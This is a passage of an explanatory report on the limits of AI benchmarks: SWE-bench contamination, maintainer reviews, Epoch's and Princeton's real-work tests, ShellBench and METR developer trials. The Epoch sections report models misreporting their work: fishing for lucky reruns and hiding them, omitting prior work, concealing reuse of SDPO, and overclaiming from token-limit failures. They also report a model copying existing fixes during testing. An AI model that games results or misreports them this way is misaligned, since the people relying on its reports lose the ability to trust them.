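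Researchers can also compare a model's results on the benchmark with its results on other tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that models recalled the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, but at most 53% of the time for files from elsewhere. The second figure is a baseline for how often a model can get the file right without having seen the benchmark.

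Researchers can also compare a model's overall score on SWE-bench Verified with its score on newer or private tasks. Codesota's *SWE-bench* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. The newer tasks are also harder, so contamination may explain only part of the gap. To measure its effect, researchers would need new tasks as difficult as the old ones.

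Another method is to check whether a model's patches copy the human ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, did this for successful patches on its own tasks. For each pair of patches, it divided the number of added lines found in both by the number found in either, so identical patches would score 1. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35, too low for wholesale copying. However, a model that remembered the idea behind a fix and rewrote it would also score low, and two programmers who independently wrote the same obvious one-line fix would score high. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes running a model on the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. But a model could also reason its way to the same obvious fix in every session.

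*BenchChecker* (2026) removes the tasks it identifies as contaminated to estimate their effect on scores. The ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lost up to 11.8% of their scores, which would turn 75% into about 66%. On tasks that take one to four hours, they lost more than 20%, which may mean models rely more on memory when a bug is hard to fix. But only 42 tasks are that long, so a handful could change the result.

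Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, rejects the view that public data makes such tests invalid. He points out that scores start near 0%, even though the answers are already online (Press, 2026). This is a good argument that exposure alone doesn't produce high scores, but it is less convincing for models trained years later, after people had copied and discussed the tasks widely online.

### What project maintainers thought of the patches

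A project can reject a patch that passes every test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The patches covered 95 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 issues. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave a reason. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI.

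METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all of them, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently often disagree about which patches are good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still an average of 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that projects would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Many of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue, despite passing the tests. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the test scores and about eight minutes based on the maintainers'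 scores, though both figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

METR does not present this as a fundamental limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to the reviewer, whereas human programmers usually revise their work. Better prompts might also remove many of the complaints about style. The conditions were somewhat artificial too, since maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. Some may have recognised the old human patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison. But METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

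The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence that the gap is widening. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the study doesn't measure how many patches by current models a project would accept.

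### Finding faulty questions by statistics

Having six engineers read every task is expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the results of many models to decide which questions an expert should inspect. They start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. If a single number really captures ability, a model's chance p of answering a question correctly is

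p = σ(θ − z)

where θ is the model's ability, z is the difficulty of the question and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula. A better model should then have a better chance on every question. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak ones pass, results on that question will have a negative correlation with total scores, and something is probably wrong with it. For most of the expert reviews, Truong and colleagues used a related measure, the average correlation between one question and all the others.

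One question they found comes from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the correct answer is the total he pays, $7. The scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models lost marks for writing the price with two decimal places, as the question does. Someone who checked only the question and the answer could easily have missed this, because the fault was in the scoring.

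Truong and colleagues had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the best result, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. The method works best with results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. It can flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest. It can't detect a faulty question that every model fails, because there are no differences between models to correlate. None of the nine benchmarks was a coding test. This limitation could matter for coding tests, since an unstated function name like the one in the pylint task may cause strong and weak models alike to fail.

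### What a high score told buyers

A company choosing a coding tool could infer from a clearly higher score that a model was better at small repairs to well-known Python libraries, but not that a model scoring 80% would complete 80% of the company's own work. Raykar (2025) notes that over 40% of the tasks come from Django, the rest come from other libraries, and none come from web applications. According to Epoch AI, an experienced engineer could do about 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

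The score also depended on the harness. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks with a minimal harness but 76.4% with Codex, the OpenAI coding product that many customers would use.

By September 2026, cost and speed were more useful than the score for choosing between the top models. These are some of Vals AI's results with the minimal harness.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
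|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | 10 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | $0.10 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 | 3 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 | 3 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.0% | $0.02 | 64 minutes |

The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by four tasks out of 500, which is well within the margin of error. The cost per task varies by a factor of more than 60.

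Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still calls SWE-bench a "reliable proxy" for coding skill. His evidence is that most people he meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI. Anthropic sells coding tools, but other evidence supports his claim for most of the benchmark's history. *BenchChecker*'s estimate of contamination is far too small to explain the rise in scores from 33% to more than 70%. METR's maintainers also accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so people who weren't relying on the tests saw the improvement too. The scores seem to have tracked real progress until about 2025, even though they overstated how much of the models' code a project could use without changes.

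### The successors

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, made by Scale AI. Its tasks are longer and cover several programming languages, and some come from private code. The Center for AI Safety adopted it for a public dashboard, as the center explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit, done with help from Claude, of 100 random tasks. Many of the tests hardly checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task contained a bug from the original project, so a correct solution would fail.

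Within five months OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Some of these tasks have overly strict tests that make models look worse, while others have tests so lenient that an incomplete patch passes, so the estimate doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low overall.

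Models could also look up the answers during the test. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix from the project's recorded history or the web in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved, according to Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen by about 55 points if the model had needed the existing fix for all of those tasks, so it could apparently solve most of them itself. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents it on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the project's later history and cutting off network access.

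In ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, models write whole programs from scratch instead of repairing old issues. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, and it favours keeping those tasks private. Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't inspect them, and an outsider was the first to report the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

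## Research and office work graded by the people who would use it

Maintainers who reviewed AI patches for METR showed how much automatic tests can miss. In 2026, researchers at Epoch AI and Princeton University extended this kind of review to office work and scientific research. They gave models tasks from real jobs, and people who needed such work decided whether the results were good enough.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

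Epoch AI began in February 2026 with a small trial, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI tools to do three tasks from his own job. He was reacting to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many occupations. Models had matched human experts on it soon after its release, yet AI's effect on the economy was still small. Ho argued that benchmarks are restricted to tidy tasks because they need to be quick and automatic, and that researchers should give up some rigour to test real work.

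| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article about supplied data | Readable, but with many small errors | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | mid-2028 |

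Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task because he wanted to reflect how he actually used AI, so the failures he saw are weak evidence of what the models could have done with better elicitation.

In the larger October test, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

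In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch graded AI models' work with rubrics, which listed the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. The score was the share of requirements met, so 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer with the same task drew a simple, clear one.

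*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results for newer models in November. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's general index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so the index did not predict a 17-point gap. Some of that gap could be chance. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, as in October, the standard error of the average difference is 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, so a 17-point gap would only just exceed the 95% margin of about 15 points.

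### Why 65% of a rubric is a failed task

An employer needs the whole task done. A research report with working links, the right length and a good title still can't be published if its main figure is wrong. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

Small chances of failure add up over the items of a rubric, as they do over the steps of a long task. A model that meets each of ten items 65% of the time, independently of the others, meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% per item, it meets all ten 14% of the time, and it would need about 93% per item to have an even chance of completing the task. Real items are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the task will fail several at once, but the average score can still rise a long way before a model completes many whole tasks.

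The items also differ in difficulty. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to automation, because the items they fail may include most of the hard ones.

It also doesn't mean that the model saves 65% of an employee's time. Someone has to find and fix the faults, and if they are scattered through the work, starting again can be quicker. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback on its article, around forty comments in all. The changes solved some problems but introduced others, and he concluded that he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch.

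Still, people's first drafts need revision too. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments on his own writing, and the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. If Epoch's employees had one attempt at these tasks and no feedback, some would presumably score below 100% as well. To find out how much of the shortfall is specific to AI, Epoch would need to grade unlabelled human first attempts with the same rubrics. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't finish Epoch's tasks alone in one attempt, but it doesn't measure how much they help an employee who works with them.

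Epoch had also removed one task because it was too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for finding limits, but it lowers the average. If 11 tasks average 65% and a twelfth scores 100%, the average of all 12 is about 68%. Over several rounds of removals, the score could stay flat while models took over more of the work. Hong and colleagues disclosed the removal, so readers can account for it.

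### GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment

In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to evaluate other AI models. It gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Counting runs that hit the token limit as wrong can make the better model look worse. In an invented example, Model A gets 90% of questions right when it has enough tokens to answer, but it reasons at length and runs out on 40% of them. Model B gets 70% right when it has enough tokens and runs out on only 4%. If the tester counts the unfinished runs as wrong, A scores 54% and B scores 67%.

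Anyone with the logs could easily have checked this by finding the runs that stopped at the token limit and rerunning a few with a higher limit to see whether answers appeared. Apple's researchers made a similar mistake when they counted impossible river crossings as failures of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra overclaimed by reporting a discovery that its evidence did not support, and the supposed discovery understated the abilities of the models it tested.

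### Shadow evaluations of AI research

Epoch's research tasks were fairly short. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations, which test a whole project. An agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't find the paper's results online or remember them from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

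Kirgis and colleagues considered the alternatives too weak. Automatically scored tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but the outcome depends heavily on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a set of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

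The team used two NeurIPS submissions. One, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other, led from the University of Toronto, was about how to detect when new data no longer resembles the old, for models that make predictions from tables of data. The human authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

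Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a 24-hour extension, through the open-source harness OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to spend on its own tokens, separate credit for running experiments, and full access to the web. It could check its remaining time and money and get reviews of its drafts from several AI tools. The researchers patched a bug in the harness and asked for a rewrite because the first versions of the papers were unreadable.

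The persona paper scored 2 and the table paper scored 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The literature searches impressed the reviewers, who found the agents' first hypotheses much like their own early ideas. The agents also managed all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The logs showed five recurring faults.

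- The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. They gave up ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data.
- They had few new ideas for fixing a weak research design. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed course after that.
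- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of their token budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its AI reviewer.
- They gradually stopped following instructions. One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

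The table paper's main claim overstated a limit. The agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data from signals inside the prediction model, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The setup may have encouraged the overstatement, since the agent had to deliver a paper and had no option to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

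A poor harness could have caused some of these faults. OpenClaw's bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. But the run with fewer restarts had the same kinds of failure. The researchers also repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness, and most of the faults reappeared. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. But it found a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

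### Small samples and declared views

Two rejections are very little statistical evidence, since they are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 78%. The stronger evidence is that both papers were far below the standard, that the logs show why, and that a different model in a different harness failed in similar ways. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account by members of the team, says they spent more than a hundred hours on the logs.

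Logs can be interpreted in many ways, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others. They disclose that some of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon. The rejections fit that position, so the team recruited coauthors with other views and, before sharing any results, asked twelve of them for predictions. The median prediction was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic.

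The coauthors still disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The paper includes this disagreement, which is useful to anyone trying to fix the problem. A harness that regularly restarts the work with a clean memory might help an agent that can't abandon a conclusion, but it would help less if the agent lacks creativity. In future studies, the team wants to include "adversarial collaborators", researchers who expect a different result and help design the test.

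The lack of blinding is harder to fix. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged a different approach too harshly. An independent expert could grade the agent's paper and the human one without labels, but would know less about the question. The agents' dense, heavily hedged prose might also reveal which paper was theirs. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and survey answers so that others could judge. They withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of the questions because the human paper was still unpublished.

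### Epoch's test of inventing a training method

In another October 2026 test, Epoch asked models to invent a new way of training language models and compared the improvement with that of a recent human invention (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Because the improvement was measured, the outcome depended less on a reviewer's opinion.

The human method, SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model gets a single reward for a whole attempt, which gives little information about which part was wrong. But a failed program often produces an error message that explains the fault. SDPO shows the model this message and compares how it would write each token after seeing the message with how it wrote it originally. Training moves the model towards the version that has seen the message, so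 it learns from every part of the attempt and needs no stronger model as a teacher.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each, without internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Both started from a strong existing method, the baseline, and Epoch measured the

share of the human gain = (model's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

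On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from repeated runs rather than a better method. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded the repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

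Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so the method will seem to work if the researcher reports only that run. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's left them out.

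Both write-ups also made the methods look more original than they were. They described in detail mechanisms that contributed little to the score, and barely mentioned earlier work that the models had relied on, as their reasoning showed. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out facts a reader needed.

While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still could not match the published score. The models therefore had trouble making the idea work, as well as coming up with it.

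Epoch chose SDPO for the comparison after it had already succeeded. Most human research projects don't produce anything as good, and a typical researcher with the same baseline and 3,000 hours of computing might also fall well short. So achieving 15% of SDPO's gain does not mean having 15% of a researcher's ability. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic could do internally, because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their own study for that reason.

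An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect supports Epoch's finding about originality. Models competed to improve a fixed measure, also without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, although the models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results.

### Checking research reports written by AI

Models don't always overstate their results. Kirgis and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of by doing the work, and found no significant cases. Their agents started with more impressive claims but dropped them when experiments contradicted them. The code the agents supplied reproduced every result in their papers. Assistant agents did invent or misstate results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. Some of the difference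 from Epoch's findings may come from the tasks, since Epoch set a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that could survive review. The studies also used different models, so the cause remains uncertain.

Anyone relying on an AI-written research report therefore can't assume that it is honest or that it is misleading. The faults Epoch found were also hard to see in the finished text. A write-up that leaves out reruns looks the same as one from a project that had none, so the checker needs the logs and the code. These can show how many runs the model made, including discarded ones, and how many ended without an answer. The checker can also rerun a method without its supposedly new part to see whether that part did anything, and search earlier papers to see whether it was new.

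This checking takes skilled people's time, which reduces what the model saves. Other models can do some of the checking. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the hand-picked data and the unsupported generalisation. But they listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents' own review tool mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Since both papers were bad, the study couldn't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a good one. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to leave the final grade to them.

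### What realistic tests cost

Grading by users measures something closer to what an employer or research funder wants to know than automatically scored questions do. It also covers skills that other tests miss. Kinniment and colleagues had similar results when METR's staff judged models' test designs, and they describe the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. But a grader may need days for one paper, so the number of tasks stays small. A developer can collect more cases, as OpenAI does when it estimates how often agents complete research tasks from its own staff, but it is then grading its own product.

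The result also depends on the graders' tastes. Some of Epoch's requirements concern its house style, and another organisation might publish a chart that Epoch's designers would reject. Staff might be strict with a system that could replace them, or lenient because they expect AI to improve quickly. Epoch's researchers kept their conclusion suitably narrow, writing that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". Readers who want to know about their own workplace would learn more by running a similar test there than by relying on Epoch's score.

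Realistic tests also go out of date quickly. An unpublished paper stops being a clean test once it appears online and models train on it, as happened with SDPO before Epoch finished writing up its results. Scores can change just as fast. Anthropic's leading model got 65% in Epoch's October report and its successor got 82% in November, while OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%. If the two rounds were equally hard, a manager who had ruled out both companies' models in October would have needed to reconsider Anthropic's within weeks. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which had successors by November.

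## What users experience and what they believe

Epoch's staff graded one attempt at each task. People who use an AI system every day also need to know how often it will succeed again, and whether they would notice when it fails. Two benchmarks released on 24 November 2026 measure repeated success.

### Easy questions in Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variations.

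Eighteen models answered the questions repeatedly. Under the lenient scoring rule, a model passes a family of question variations if it gets at least one answer right. Under the strict rule, it must answer every variation correctly on every attempt. The five best models got 96–98% of individual answers right and passed every family under the lenient rule, but averaged 85.8% under the strict one. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The least reliable model scored 80 points lower under the strict rule than under the lenient one.

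The best model's strict score of 92.4% counts a family as correct only if all four answers are right. A model that gets each answer right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 92% of families. Someone who asks GPT-6.2 Astra one of these questions once can expect a 2–4% chance of a wrong answer. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, misreads the strict score when he writes that the best model fails nearly 8% of the time, as does Rojas in writing that it gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong.

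The rate is probably lower still on ordinary easy questions. The researchers began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of similar kinds. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong within four attempts, and only if such a failure would look absurd. Failures of visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so people who only type text should see fewer of these mistakes.

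### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks modelled on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. An agent might have to book a venue or sort out an invoice, usually starting with a workspace of nearly 200 files, including emails, receipts and outdated records. In 90 of the tasks, a language model grades the result against yes-or-no criteria, typically seven or eight, and the attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Just over half of the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply.

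The November results covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models in five harnesses. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5% and that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. A December revision brought the totals to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The top score stayed the same, but the share of attempts with a safety failure rose to 17.1%.

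The 62.5% is an average over five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort, so a user who picks good settings can do better. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8% overall, but 66.4% at its highest effort and 70.0% at that effort in the Pi harness. Among the five best models, changing the harness typically moved the score by 9.6 points and changing the model by 7.9. The price varied much more than the score. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, compared with $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra.

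Many failures were partial. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for dinner and name the files it used to check the budget and the timing. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed, and 518 failed solely because they left out file names. The request asked for those names, so the criterion was fair, but a user who just wanted somewhere to eat would have been happy with 98% of the answers. Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so the phrase "fail four in ten everyday tasks" probably overstates how often the main job goes wrong.

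The safety figure also needs careful interpretation because it measures unmet requirements, not harm. In the task with the most safety failures, 76% of attempts did not properly cover a child's school pickup, but an answer could fail just by not mentioning the pickup. Other failures were more directly dangerous. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts broke a rule against recommending duplicate or incorrect payments.

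The grader made mistakes too. Human annotators checked 278 of its verdicts on single criteria and agreed with 186 of its 198 passes, but only 64 of its 80 fails. For safety criteria, they agreed with just 10 of 17 fails. The sample is small, but it suggests the true rate of safety failures may be well below 17.1%. A wrong fail on one criterion also makes the whole attempt count as a failure. The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, and it finished third. Koc and colleagues did not compare its verdicts on whole tasks with human ones.

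A user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed some of the safety failures. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Each agent had three attempts at every task in every setting, which makes it possible to compare two kinds of success. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

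chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k attempts = pᵏ

The table applies the formulas to GPT-6 Astra, with p = 0.625 and k = 3, and compares them with what happened.

| GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench | At least one success in three | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|
| If attempts were independent | 94.7% | 24.4% |
| If a task always had the same result | 62.5% | 62.5% |
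| Actual result | 75.1% | 48.8% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in 48.8% of cases and failed every time in 24.9%. In the remaining 26.3%, the result varied between attempts, even though the task, harness and settings were the same.

A user who can recognise a bad result and try again gets something like the 75% success rate. Someone who gives the agent the same chore every week without checking the results needs it to succeed every time, and it would succeed three weeks in a row on only about half of such chores. Across all the models, 59.9% of cases had at least one success in three attempts, and 26.5% had three.

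### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Retrying only helps people who can tell when the AI has failed. In 2025, METR tested a related judgment by checking whether programmers knew if AI was saving them time.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

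METR measured the change in working time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers had forecast a saving of 24%. After the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. A job that would have taken two hours took nearly two hours and 23 minutes, while the developer believed it had taken about an hour and 36 minutes. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

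The developers could ignore the AI whenever they didn't expect it to help. If they had judged this well, being allowed to use it should hardly have slowed them down. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about people's judgment than it would have been if it had forced them to use AI.

The study has weaknesses. It had only 16 participants, only 44% of them had used Cursor before, and they reported their own working times. METR investigated 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this kind of project. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not imply that AI was useless for other kinds of work, that later models would fail to help in the same setting, or that the same models couldn't help with better prompts and tools.

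### Why the repeat was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's results were unreliable.

| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
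| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero change. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger than these estimates because of who took part and what they chose to work on. A growing number of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

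An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI therefore cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps four of those five tasks out of the trial, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, so the measured saving is only 8%.

Working time was also harder to measure than before. Some developers ran an agent on one task while they did another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. Others produced different work when they had AI, such as more tests or documentation. Some also took on different kinds of tasks, so the time saved on a task may be a poor measure of how much more useful work they did. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately in a May 2026 survey, though the answers still depend on people's own estimates.

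In METR's next design, all participants used AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time for the same task, speeding up a script that trains a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

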